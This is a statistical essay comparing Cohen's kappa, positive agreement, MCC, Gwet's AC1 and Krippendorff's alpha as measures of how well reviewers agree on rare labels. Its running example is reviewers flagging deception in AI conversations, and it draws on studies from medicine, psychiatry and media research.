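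Positive agreement is not corrected for chance. This hardly matters at a flag rate of 1.5%, but it matters a great deal when a label is common. For example, *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) used an AI model to label emotions in posts about the harm that the QAnon conspiracy movement does to relationships. For sadness, which appeared in 96% of the validation sample, the model had an F1 of 0.946 against one of the human raters but a kappa of only 0.26. The paper considers F1 and raw agreement better guides to the model's usefulness. But the F1 and kappa values together imply that chance alone would have produced an F1 of about 0.93. They also imply a negative agreement of about 0.29, so the model and the rater seldom agreed on which posts were not sad.

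The rarity of a behavior also affects positive agreement. Suppose two reviewers each catch a fixed share of real cases and wrongly flag a fixed share of harmless conversations. As the behavior becomes rarer, a larger share of their flags are mistaken, and a smaller share match unless the reviewers make the same mistakes. Equally careful reviewers could therefore have a positive agreement of 0.33 on ordinary conversations and 0.80 on conversations chosen because they looked suspicious.

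Like kappa, positive agreement does not account for cases that every reviewer missed, and negative agreement counts them as successes. If neither reviewer flags anything, positive agreement and kappa are both undefined, while negative agreement is 1.

### Reporting a score for each label

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, searched 128,569 public chatbot conversations for "constructive" messages, in which users test, revise or extend an idea. An AI model gave that label to 4.9% of user messages. Because many of their labels were rare, they reported agreement on each one using F1, Gwet's AC1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). They treated an F1 of about 0.70 as acceptable for a rare label that is hard to define, and 0.80 as strong. Two people labeling constructive messages independently reached an F1 of 0.85 in conversations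 about coding and 0.89 in conversations about writing.

MCC is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no labels:

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) equals kappa when both reviewers flag equally often, so it is 0.32 for the rare behavior. When one reviewer flags 25 conversations and the other flags only 5 of those, MCC rises to 0.44, while positive agreement and kappa are both 0.33. MCC is therefore a poor way to detect that one reviewer flags far more than the other.

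Unlike F1, MCC treats the two labels alike, so it can reveal weak agreement on the less common one. When Chen and colleagues checked whether 210 conversations were in English, F1 was 0.998 but MCC was 0.705. Those figures fit a sample in which 208 conversations were labeled English in both sets of labels, one was labeled not English in both, and one was labeled differently in each. In such a sample, agreement is nearly perfect for English but only 0.67 for other languages.

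Chen and colleagues also compared the AI model's labels with human-confirmed ones and found an F1 of 0.92 for constructive messages. The model had labeled half of the 600 messages in that check as constructive, about ten times the share in the full collection. People found 38 constructive messages among the other 300. If the model missed constructive messages at a similar rate throughout the collection, it would miss more than twice as many as it correctly found, and F1 would be about 0.45.

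## Is a low kappa on a rare behavior a flaw in the statistic or a warning about the labels?

Kappa and positive agreement are nearly equal on a rare label, so switching from one to the other doesn't explain a value of 0.32. The reviewers may be careless, or the behavior may be so rare that even good reviewers' flags seldom match.

### Two reviewers of fixed skill

Suppose that a share q of conversations contain the behavior, so that q is the prevalence. Two reviewers have the same sensitivity and the same specificity. They also make their mistakes independently, meaning that one reviewer's mistake on a conversation doesn't make a mistake by the other more or less likely. Each reviewer's flag rate is then

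p = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × (1 − specificity)

and the share of conversations that both flag is

q × sensitivity² + (1 − q) × (1 − specificity)²

For two reviewers with the same flag rate, kappa simplifies to

kappa = (share that both flag − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Putting the model's two expressions into the top line and simplifying leaves q(1 − q) times the square of a difference: the rate at which a reviewer flags real cases minus the rate at which they flag everything else. That difference is sensitivity + specificity − 1, so

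kappa = q(1 − q)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / (p(1 − p))

The formula comes from *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979). The table applies it to reviewers who catch 90% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of the other conversations.

| Prevalence | Flag rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 90.0% | 0.80 | 99% |
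| 10% | 9.9% | 96.4% | 0.80 | 91% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 97.9% | 0.42 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 98.0% | 0.07 | 8% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row, but their flags are much less likely to be correct in the bottom row than in the top one. At a prevalence of 10%, each reviewer correctly flags 90 of every 1,000 conversations and wrongly flags 9. At 0.1%, only one conversation in 1,000 is a real case, but each reviewer still wrongly flags 10. Raw agreement rises slightly as prevalence falls, because reviewers with a specificity of 0.99 agree more often on harmless conversations than on real cases.

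For these reviewers, kappa peaks at 0.83 when a quarter of conversations contain the behavior. It falls on either side of that peak, which is why it has the same value at 10% and 50%. Below 10% it drops quickly and is close to sensitivity multiplied by precision. Precision is the chance that a conversation flagged by one reviewer is a real case, and sensitivity is the chance that the other reviewer also flags it if it is real. At a prevalence of 1%, that product is 0.90 × 0.48 = 0.43, and kappa is 0.42.

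### The case against kappa

The top and bottom rows describe the same two reviewers, but a team that used kappa to decide who needed retraining would praise them for the top row and retrain them for the bottom one. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) called low kappas of this kind paradoxical, and many statisticians have agreed that reviewers shouldn't get a worse score because the behavior they are looking for is rare.

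Kraemer's own example supports them. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95 and the prevalence is 5%, kappa is 0.448. Kraemer remarks that it would be hard to name a medical test that does better than 0.95 on both, so 0.448 may be close to the best achievable kappa in such a population. In *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, Uebersax (1987) shows that when both are 0.80, kappa is 0.36 if half the patients are ill and 0.17 if a tenth are. Uebersax worries that a researcher who relied on the usual verbal scales for kappa could discard a useful procedure.

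Critics also object to how kappa defines chance. In the rare-behavior example, chance agreement is 0.97, so the calculation treats nearly all of the 975 conversations that neither reviewer flagged as matches that could have happened by chance. But if most conversations contain no deception, reviewers who leave most of them unflagged are doing their job. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (2024) argues that kappa gives no credit for agreement due to expertise, and that it is unrealistic to model people as always guessing when they label.

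Grove and colleagues went further in 1981 and recommended not using kappa at all for conditions with a prevalence of 5% or less, according to *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement* (Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern, 1996). That rule would exclude kappa for most labels of AI misbehavior in ordinary conversations.

However, some of the examples critics use compare reviewers of different skill. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) rebalances the results of a study of 60 eyes so that kappa rises from 0.18 to 0.77 while raw agreement stays at 88%. But of the eyes that either examiner labeled "no", the two agreed on only 1 of 8 in the original table and 26 of 33 in the rebalanced one. Raw agreement also depends on prevalence, so holding it fixed while changing the prevalence means changing the reviewers' skill.

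### The case for kappa

Defenders reply that kappa describes agreement between reviewers in a particular population, so it should change when the population does. Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence does not matter. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, repeat that critics have exaggerated the problem and that any reasonable measure must depend on both the agreement rate and the prevalence.

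One of their arguments starts from the lowest raw agreement two reviewers could have. If both flag 15% of cases, they can disagree on at most 30%, so their raw agreement is at least 70%. In the rare-behavior example, both reviewers flag 15 of 1,000 conversations, so they can disagree on at most 30, and their raw agreement is at least 97%. The observed 98% is only a third of the way from that minimum to 100%.

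Hoehler argued in 2000 that the paradoxes look less strange if one treats each reviewer as a test for the other's labels. The first reviewer flags 5 of the 15 conversations that the second flagged, or 33%, and 10 of the 985 that the second did not flag, or 1%. The difference is 0.333 − 0.010 = 0.32, which is kappa. Kraemer had already proved that this difference equals kappa whenever two reviewers flag at the same rate. Kappa can therefore be read, without any assumption about guessing, as the difference that one reviewer's flag makes to the chance that another will flag the same conversation.

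The strongest evidence for kappa's defenders comes from research on how mistaken labels weaken an association between two variables, such as exposure to a chemical and a disease. Thompson and Walter (1988) concluded in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* that under certain conditions kappa indicates how much the labels will distort the association, and so measures validity as well as reliability.

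Suppose the reviewers in the table compare two AI models, one of which deceives users twice as often as the other. If the true rates are 20% and 10%, the reviewers will flag the worse model 1.9 times as often. If the rates are 2% and 1%, they will flag it 1.5 times as often. At 0.2% and 0.1%, they will flag it only 1.08 times as often, because most of the flags on both models will be mistakes.

Kraemer also worked out how much unreliable labels increase the sample size a study needs. To detect a weak association as easily as with perfect labels, a study needs roughly 1/kappa times as many items, provided that the other variable (here, which model produced the conversation) contains no errors. The reviewers in the table would need about 2.4 times as many conversations at a prevalence of 1%, and about 14 times as many at 0.1%. Sensitivity and specificity alone would not reveal this difference,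 because they are the same in both rows.

Kraemer wrote that the kappa of 0.448 would reflect "not error, but low prevalence". That is fair to the diagnosticians, who could hardly do better than a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. But at a prevalence of 5%, half of the patients they diagnose with the disease do not have it. Kraemer therefore recommends using larger samples or several independent diagnoses per patient. By the Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average, averaging three independent diagnoses would raise 0.448 to 0.71.

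Both sides are therefore partly right. Kappa is a poor way to compare the skill of reviewers who worked on populations with different prevalences, but a fair measure of how useful their labels are in the population each one labeled. In the model, kappa is the square of the correlation between either reviewer's labels and the truth, so that correlation falls from 0.89 at 50% prevalence to 0.27 at 0.1%.

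### What a kappa of 0.32 implies about accuracy

A single kappa value doesn't show whether it is low because of the reviewers or because the behavior is rare. Uebersax points out that many different combinations of reviewers and cases can produce the same value. In the rare-behavior example, the flag rate is 1.5% and kappa is 0.32. If the reviewers are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, all of the following combinations fit those figures.

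| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 99.0% | 33% |
| 1% | 70% | 99.2% | 47% |
| 2% | 50% | 99.5% | 66% |
| 4.5% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

The reviewers in the top row miss almost no real cases, but two thirds of their flags are mistakes. Those in the bottom row never flag a harmless conversation, but each misses two thirds of the real cases. The top pair would be useful for finding conversations for someone else to check, and the bottom pair for picking out examples that are certain to be real. The top pair's flag rate would overestimate how common the behavior is by a factor of three, and the bottom pair's would underestimate it by the same factor.

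The labels have a serious weakness in every row. Sensitivity multiplied by precision is always about a third, so the two can't both be above 58%. A low kappa on a rare label is therefore a warning about the labels, even though it doesn't identify what is wrong with them.

This limit assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. It could fail if each reviewer tended to catch the cases that the other missed. For example, the real cases could be exactly the 25 conversations with at least one flag, which would give each reviewer 60% sensitivity and 100% precision. But if two independent reviewers each caught 60% of 25 cases, they would on average both catch 9 and both miss 4. For them to both catch only 5, they would have to never miss the same case, which would rarely happen when people work separately from the same instructions.

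### The dispute between Zhao and Krippendorff

Researchers who study the content of news and other media, where alpha is the usual coefficient, have had the same argument for more than a decade. In *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012) examined 22 measures of agreement and identified 24 assumptions behind them, which they illustrated with 13 paradoxes and nine "abnormalities". In their view, all 22 measures rely on unrealistic assumptions about how people label, and alpha has more of these problems than any other.

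Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, explain one of the objections in terms of how hard the labeling task is. People guess more on hard tasks, so more of their agreement should be due to chance. They cite a controlled experiment and a simulation in which the chance agreement calculated for alpha instead fell as the task became harder. They conclude that this figure mostly measures how unevenly the labels divide. In the rare-behavior example, chance agreement is 0.97 however hard the reviewers found the conversations to label, because the calculation uses only the number of flags.

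In 2013, Krippendorff replied to Zhao, Liu and Deng that most of their discoveries came from "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language". His defense depends on what reliability means. *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to the coefficients in a text-analysis program, gives Krippendorff's definition of reliability as the ability to rely on data, with agreement between people who label independently as the evidence for it. By this standard, labels have to distinguish one item from another. Krippendorff describes an alpha of 0 as the result when observers cannot tell the items apart or assign their labels at random. Two reviewers who leave every conversation unflagged agree perfectly, but their labels don't show which conversations are deceptive.

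Krippendorff had also argued in 2011 that data with little variation contain little information about reliability. He proposed two measures of that information to accompany alpha, and compared them to the power of a statistical test. For example, with 1,000 conversations and 20 disagreements, the usual approximate 95% interval for kappa is 0.94 to 0.98 if each reviewer flags half of the conversations, but 0.10 to 0.54 in the rare-behavior example. Only 25 conversations in the rare-behavior example received a flag from anyone, and the other 975 provide almost no evidence about whether the reviewers would recognize deception if they saw it. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens likewise warn that kappa has large standard errors when the categories are very uneven.

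Zhao's side made two replies. First, *We Agreed to Measure Agreement* (2018) argues that researchers had always defined reliability between coders as agreement between coders. It says Krippendorff had presented alpha as a measure of that agreement and redefined reliability only when evidence mounted that alpha measured it badly. If alpha now measures something else, the paper argues, the search for a good measure of agreement should continue. Second, Feng and Zhao say that the paradox persists even in data that contain enough information by Krippendorff's own criteria.

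More data would not remove a low kappa. If the reviewers labeled 100,000 conversations and every cell of the table grew a hundredfold, kappa would still be 0.32, and the 95% interval would narrow to between 0.30 and 0.35. Having too little data makes the result uncertain but doesn't explain why it is low. The larger study would establish that only about a third of each reviewer's flags match the other's, so the low kappa would not look like an artifact.

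The complaint about redefinition has some basis, since Krippendorff did describe alpha as a measure of agreement among observers, but it doesn't change what a team that wants to use the flags can conclude from the number. Raw agreement already measures how often the team's reviewers give the same label, and the team also needs to know whether one person's flag predicts another's. The critics' better point is that chance agreement doesn't estimate how much anyone guessed. Reports that describe kappa as "agreement after removing guesses" are therefore wrong. Zhao and colleagues later tested such assumptions in an experiment that bears on Gwet's AC1.

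Kappa's assumptions about guessing can also make it too high. *The Meaning of Kappa* (Guggenmoos-Holzmann, 1996) divides items into those a reviewer labels with certainty and those the reviewer guesses. Kappa equals the share labeled with certainty only if guesses come out positive as often as the certain labels do. To test this, a pathologist examined 70 prostate biopsies for cancer three times each, in random order. Kappa was 0.79, but a model that estimated the guessing rate from the data put the certain share at 0.65. The margin of error was wide, but that model fitted the data significantly better than kappa's assumption did.

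### Accuracy can change with rarity

The model holds sensitivity and specificity fixed as the behavior becomes rarer, but both may change with real reviewers. Langenbucher and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing diagnoses of dependence under two editions of the American psychiatric manual, so two sets of rules took the place of two reviewers. They used interviews with 370 people who used alcohol or other drugs, and compared the diagnoses for all participants, for those who had used a particular drug regularly or at least several times, and for those with at least one symptom of dependence on it.

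Agreement was higher where dependence was rarer. For opiates, the newer edition classed 16% of all participants as dependent, and kappa was 0.90. Among people with at least one symptom, it classed 66% as dependent, and kappa was 0.73. Specificity, measured against the older edition, fell from 0.99 in the full group to 0.92 among people with symptoms. The full group included many people who had never taken opiates, and they are easy to classify.

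AI conversations may work in a similar way. A request to convert a recipe to metric units offers little that anyone could mistake for deception, so reviewers may wrongly flag far fewer ordinary conversations than suspicious ones. At a prevalence of 1%, raising specificity from 0.99 to 0.999 raises kappa from 0.42 to 0.81 and precision from 48% to 90%. A team with a low kappa on a rare label therefore can't assume that rarity alone explains it.

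Uebersax describes another kind of reviewer, whose kappa may not fall as the condition becomes rarer. These reviewers recognize 80% of real cases and 80% of harmless ones with certainty. They guess on the rest, flagging a smaller share when the condition is rarer. Kappa is then 0.80 at every prevalence because the labels stay good. Even at a prevalence of 1%, about 80% of the reviewers' flags are correct.

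### Shared mistakes

Uebersax's reviewers also have a higher kappa than their accuracy alone would produce. At a prevalence of 1%, their sensitivity is about 0.80 and their specificity is 0.998. Two reviewers with the same accuracy who made mistakes independently would have a kappa of 0.64, but theirs is 0.80. They agree more because both are certain about the same conversations and unsure about the same ones, so they usually miss the same cases.

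Reviewers who never speak to each other can still tend to miss the same cases, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of real cases. If every case is equally hard, both will catch the same case 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). But if half the cases are obvious and each reviewer catches 90% of those and 50% of the rest, both will catch the same case 53% of the time. Uebersax considers independent mistakes plausible when a condition is simply present or absent, but not when it comes in degrees, as deception and sycophancy often do.

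Shared false alarms have a larger effect on kappa when the label is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, two reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 each flag 9 real cases and about 10 harmless conversations in every 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, they almost never flag the same harmless conversation, and kappa is 0.42. If both tend to mistake role-play for deception, and half of each reviewer's false alarms coincide with the other's, kappa rises to 0.68. If all of their false alarms coincide, kappa is 0.95. Precision is 48% in all three cases, so more than half of each reviewer's flags are wrong.

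Thompson and Walter include this caution in their own defense of kappa as a sign of validity. Krippendorff lists several practices that make agreement deceptively high, including choosing coders who know each other well and giving them undocumented training. Because shared mistakes raise kappa, a low kappa is stronger evidence of bad labels than a high kappa is of good ones.

More agreement data of the same kind will not show whether reviewers agree because they are both right or because they made the same mistake. Uebersax suggests comparing routine diagnoses with those of a panel of experts who have much more information about each patient. The panel's diagnoses would not be certain either, but they would allow separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A similar check on conversations that two reviewers both flagged could find role-play that they both mistook for misbehavior.

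## Does Gwet's AC1 solve the problem?

Researchers who get a low kappa on a rare label often report Gwet's AC1 as well, as Rowe and colleagues did for their Reddit summaries. In the rare-behavior example, AC1 is 0.98 and kappa is 0.32. But AC1 would still be 0.97 if the two reviewers had each flagged 15 conversations with none in common. AC1 avoids the paradox by staying close to raw agreement, so on a rare label it can't show whether reviewers flagged the same conversations.

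### How AC1 estimates chance agreement

Kappa's chance term treats every label as a possible guess, but Gwet objects that people guess only when they are unsure. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) therefore derives AC1 from a model in which a reviewer labels some conversations with certainty, and always correctly, and flips a fair coin for the rest. An agreement counts as chance if at least one of the two reviewers flipped a coin.

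When one reviewer flips a fair coin, the two labels match half the time, whatever the other reviewer does. Chance agreement is therefore half the share of conversations that involve a coin flip. Nobody can observe that share directly, because a label from a coin flip looks the same as a certain one, so Gwet estimates it from p, the average of the two flag rates. Reviewers who flipped coins for everything would flag about half of the conversations. If nearly all the labels are the same, few of them can have come from coin flips. The variance of a yes-or-no label, p(1 − p), follows this pattern. It is 0 when all labels are the same and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they divide evenly. Gwet divides the variance by that maximum:

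share of conversations with a coin flip ≈ p(1 − p) / 0.25 = 4p(1 − p)

Half of this share gives the chance term:

chance agreement = 2p(1 − p)

In the example, p is 0.015, so 4p(1 − p) is 0.0591. By this estimate, about 59 of the 1,000 conversations involved a coin flip, and the reviewers agreed by luck on half of them, or 29.55. Then

AC1 = (0.98 − 0.02955) / (1 − 0.02955) = 0.95045 / 0.97045 = 0.98

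According to *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, if we could identify and remove the conversations on which the reviewers agreed by chance, AC1 would be the share of the remaining conversations on which they agree. Here that is 950.45 out of 970.45.

PABAK, the adjusted kappa that equals 2 × raw agreement − 1, in effect assumes coin flips for every conversation.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement in the example | Score |
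|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| AC1 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

AC1's chance term never exceeds 0.5, so AC1 always lies between PABAK and raw agreement. If two reviewers agree on 98% of conversations, their AC1 is between 0.96 and 0.98, regardless of which label they agreed on.

The assumption that unsure reviewers flip a fair coin is questionable for a rare behavior. Some statisticians have suggested that they guess in proportion to their usual flag rates instead. Gwet replies in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* that a reviewer who thinks one label is more likely should choose it, and that the choice is then not random. But a reviewer looking for deception will usually leave a doubtful conversation unflagged. Suppose both reviewers are unsure about the same 200 conversations and leave them all unflagged. Their guesses add no flags, so the estimate of coin flips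 stays at 59, and AC1 counts the 200 matching guesses as informed agreement.

### The evidence for AC1

Gwet's main argument is that good raters should get a high score whether the behavior is common or rare. In 2002, Gwet calculated the coefficients for two raters who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 and so agree on 82% of subjects at any prevalence. As the prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.07, while AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.78. Gwet considers kappa's fall contrary to common sense, but at a prevalence of 1% only about 8% of these raters' positive labels would be correct, so a low score is not obviously wrong.

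Gwet also used a 2008 simulation to test which coefficient came closest to a known "true" reliability. The simulated raters labeled between 20 and 100 subjects, of whom about 95% had the trait. When each rater flipped a coin for 5% of subjects, AC1 was within 1% of the true value on average. PABAK was about 4% to 5% too low, and kappa was 32% to 39% too low.

AC1 also varied less from sample to sample. With 100 subjects, its standard error in the simulation was about 0.03, compared with 0.16 for kappa. According to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), Konstantinidis, Le and Gao found a similar advantage in simulations with several raters and recommended AC1 for small samples with a dominant label. But AC1's error is smaller partly because AC1 can take only a narrow range of values. In the rare-behavior example, where each reviewer flags 15 conversations, AC1 can't fall below 0.97. Its approximate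 95% interval of 0.97 to 0.99 therefore covers more than half of its possible range, even though it is much narrower than kappa's interval of 0.10 to 0.54.

The best-known test on real data is *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote. Nine raters, most of them psychiatrists, worked in pairs to interview 67 patients in Thailand and decide which of 12 personality disorders each patient had. The two interviews took place four to six weeks apart. The paper compares the coefficients for four of the pairs, who saw 8 to 19 patients each. AC1 ranged from 0.75 to 1 and kappa from 0 to 1.

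Kappa and AC1 were similar when a disorder was fairly common. One pair of raters diagnosed obsessive-compulsive personality disorder in about a third of their patients, with a kappa of 0.88 and an AC1 of 0.90. The largest gaps were in four comparisons where kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.86 or 0.89. In each of those, one rater diagnosed the disorder in a single patient and the other diagnosed it in nobody, so they disagreed about the only positive diagnosis. Wongpakaran and colleagues conclude that AC1 is superior, largely because it stayed close to raw agreement, but by that criterion raw agreement itself would be better still.

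In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala use the same standard to compare six coefficients. In one of their tables, two raters agree that 90 of 100 subjects are positive and disagree on the other 10. AC1 is 0.89, PABAK is 0.80 and kappa is −0.05. They also plot the coefficients against prevalence for raters of fixed accuracy. When sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, AC1 changes less than kappa at extreme prevalences. At a prevalence of 1%, such raters would have an AC1 of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.14, and about 16% of their positive labels would be correct.

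Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different coefficient, the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala had proposed earlier. It divides a² + d² by the sum of two products. One is the product of the two reviewers' counts of flagged conversations, and the other is the product of their counts of unflagged conversations. B is 0.98 for the rare-behavior example and would be 0.97 if none of the flags matched, so it has the same limitation as AC1.

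### An experiment with known answers

Zhao and colleagues, the critics of alpha from the previous section, published a more demanding test in 2022. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, and the researchers knew every correct answer. They assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of judgments. They varied the task's difficulty, the number of possible answers and how unevenly the correct answers were divided.

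Zhao and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could estimate how much agreement came from guessing. People who guessed were almost always choosing between the two longest bars, so two guessers would match on the wrong bar about as often as on the right one. The researchers therefore doubled the number of wrong agreements to estimate chance agreement, then subtracted that estimate from raw agreement to get true reliability.

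True reliability averaged 0.56. AC1 came closest, with an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.13 for raw agreement and about 0.32 for kappa, pi and alpha. Raw agreement was best at ranking the sessions from least to most reliable. It accounted for 84% of the variation in true reliability, while AC1 accounted for 72% and the other three for 31%.

Kappa, pi and alpha did worst when one answer dominated. Their average fell from about 0.37 when the correct answers were evenly divided to about 0.04 when 99% of them were the same, although true reliability hardly changed.

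These results support the critics' view that kappa's chance term is a poor estimate of guessing. Guessing produced only 13 percentage points of agreement on average, but kappa's chance term was 50 points when answers were evenly divided and 68 points when they were most uneven. AC1's chance term was closer on average, but it explained less than 8% of the variation in actual chance agreement. People guessed more on harder tasks, and AC1's formula doesn't include difficulty. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of AC1's accuracy to errors that happened to offset each other.

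### What counts as true reliability

In the bar experiment, true reliability is the share of correct agreements minus the share of wrong ones. This definition gives equal weight to correct agreements on the common answer and on the rare one. Suppose 1% of 1,000 conversations contain deception and two reviewers flag nothing. They agree correctly on 990 conversations and wrongly on 10, so their true reliability by this definition is 0.98, even though they missed every case of deception.

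The experiment's most striking result is also less damaging to kappa than it looks. Suppose two raters each judge 80% of items correctly, whichever of two answers is right. Their kappa is 0.36 when the correct answers are evenly divided and 0.02 when one answer is correct for only 1% of items, which is close to the drop Zhao and colleagues observed. True reliability is the same in both cases because the raters are equally accurate overall. But in the uneven case, each rater gives the rare answer to about 21 items in 100, and only 4% of those answers are right, so their rare labels are almost worthless.

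Vach and Gerke make a related objection to Gwet's simulation. Gwet defined the true value within the same framework that produced AC1, so it is no surprise that AC1 came closest. The algebra supports them. In Gwet's model, a conversation with a coin flip is equally likely to end in agreement or disagreement, so chance agreement must equal the disagreement rate. True reliability is therefore

(2 × raw agreement − 1) / raw agreement

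This is 0.96 / 0.98 = 0.98 for any two reviewers who agree on 98% of conversations, whether they share 490 flags or 5.

Gwet's model can reproduce the rare-behavior example. If 5 of the 1,000 conversations contain the behavior and each reviewer flips a coin for about 20 others, each will flag the 5 real cases and about 10 harmless conversations. Two thirds of their flags are wrong, but their true reliability is 0.98 because they label the vast majority of conversations correctly and with certainty. This definition of reliability counts every correct agreement alike, so it can't show whether a coefficient works for rare labels, where a team needs to know whether it can trust the flags.

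### Vach and Gerke's critique

Vach and Gerke point out that Gwet's formula for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is also the share of conversations on which two reviewers would disagree if they flagged independently at the same rate p. In their view, AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with an expected *disagreement*, which they find counterintuitive.

The effect is easiest to see by writing both coefficients in terms of the 20 disagreements. Independent reviewers with a flag rate of 1.5% would disagree on 29.55 conversations and agree on 970.45:

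kappa = 1 − 20 / 29.55 = 0.32

AC1 = 1 − 20 / 970.45 = 0.98

Gwet could answer that 2p(1 − p) is half the estimated share of coin flips, and that it doesn't matter if the same expression also describes something else. Vach and Gerke's stronger criticism is that, at a fixed level of raw agreement, AC1 rises as the label becomes rarer. The table uses the earlier cases in which each of two reviewers flags 10 conversations that the other does not.

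| Both flag | Neither flags | Positive agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 490 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.960 |
| 90 | 890 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.976 |
| 15 | 965 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.979 |
| 5 | 975 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.979 |
| 0 | 980 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.980 |

AC1 is highest in the bottom row, where the reviewers never flag the same conversation. Hoek and Scholman (2017), in *Evaluating discourse annotation*, found the same pattern in tables of 120 items with 83% raw agreement. AC1 rose from 0.67 when the labels were evenly divided to 0.80 when the coders never agreed on the rarer label. Hoek and Scholman call this counterintuitive. They also see a problem with the second table's kappa of −0.09, because it implies that the coders did no better than guessing, when they had probably recognized at least some of the common items with certainty.

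Vach and Gerke's third point is that AC1 can be high when one reviewer's labels have no connection with the other's. Two reviewers who each flag 1.5% of conversations at random agree on 97.045% of them, so

AC1 = (0.97045 − 0.02955) / (1 − 0.02955) = 0.97

Now suppose that each reviewer flags 15 conversations and that they never choose the same one. They disagree on 30 conversations, the most possible:

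AC1 = (0.97 − 0.02955) / (1 − 0.02955) = 0.97

Kappa is 0 for the random pair and −0.02 for the pair with no matches. Vach and Gerke give a similar example with a common label. Two raters who each label 90% of cases positive must agree on at least 80% of all cases. At that minimum, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

The 0.97 is defensible under Gwet's model. When no conversation contains the behavior, a pair of reviewers who flag 1.5% of conversations at random produce the same table, on average, as a pair who correctly recognize 97% of conversations as harmless and flip a coin for the other 3%. The second pair would deserve credit for what they recognized. But the table doesn't show whether the reviewers recognized anything or just left most conversations unflagged, so AC1 gives both pairs the same score.

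A reviewer who never flags anything gets an even higher AC1. Measured against the first reviewer in the example, who flags 15 conversations, this reviewer has an AC1 of 0.985, while the second reviewer, who flags five of the same conversations, has an AC1 of 0.979. If neither reviewer flags anything, AC1 is 1, whereas kappa is undefined. *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* defends the value of 1 by arguing that raters who put every subject in one category "must know what they are doing", but they may instead have stopped paying attention.

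AC1 doesn't reveal unequal flag rates either, because its chance term depends only on the reviewers' average flag rate. If one reviewer flags 25 conversations and the other flags 5 of those, AC1 is 0.979, the same as when each flags 15 and they have 5 in common. In Gwet's earlier tables with 60% raw agreement, AC1 was higher for the raters with similar totals (0.27) than for those with different totals (0.21), as Gwet thought it should be, but only because the average rates also differed.

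*Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing of Automated Neonatal Seizure Detection* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using simulations that varied how much raters disagreed and how uneven the two categories were. Once one category was more than ten times as common as the other, AC1 no longer changed with the level of disagreement. Kappa still ranged from about 0 to 1 when the ratio was 50 to 1. The paper warns against using AC1 as the only measure for very uneven data, because it doesn't sufficiently reflect disagreement about the less common category.

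### AC1 for reviewers of fixed skill

The same problem appears with reviewers who have some skill. The table adds AC1 to the earlier results for two reviewers who each catch 90% of real cases, wrongly flag 1% of other conversations and make mistakes independently.

| Prevalence | Precision | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 48% | 0.42 | 0.98 |
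| 0.1% | 8% | 0.07 | 0.98 |

AC1 is lowest at a prevalence of 50%, where almost every flag is correct, and highest at 0.1%, where 92% of the flags are wrong. If no conversation contained the behavior, every flag would be wrong, but AC1 would still be 0.98.

AC1 does respond to the reviewers' accuracy on harmless conversations. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would fall from 0.98 to 0.78 if they wrongly flagged 10% of those conversations instead of 1%. But when real cases are this rare, the share of them that reviewers catch has almost no effect on AC1. It would still be 0.98 if reviewers caught only 10% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. A team looking for deception therefore couldn't tell from AC1 that its reviewers were missing most of it.

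### What a high AC1 can certify

A high AC1 means that the reviewers seldom disagree. That can be useful to a team that only needs most of its labels to match. For example, if the team plans to use the unflagged conversations as ordinary examples and discard the flagged ones, a few disputed flags may not matter. AC1 is low only when the reviewers disagree often, so a low value is also useful to know. When labels divide about evenly, AC1 and kappa are usually close, so the choice between them matters little.

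A high AC1 on a rare label doesn't show that the reviewers can recognize the behavior, that their flags match, or that the flags are correct. Gwet acknowledged part of this in 2002, writing that overall coefficients give a broad picture but can't be used to answer every specific question about a study. Researchers who want to know about agreement on positive labels should use a statistic calculated for that category, such as positive agreement, which is 0.33 in the example.

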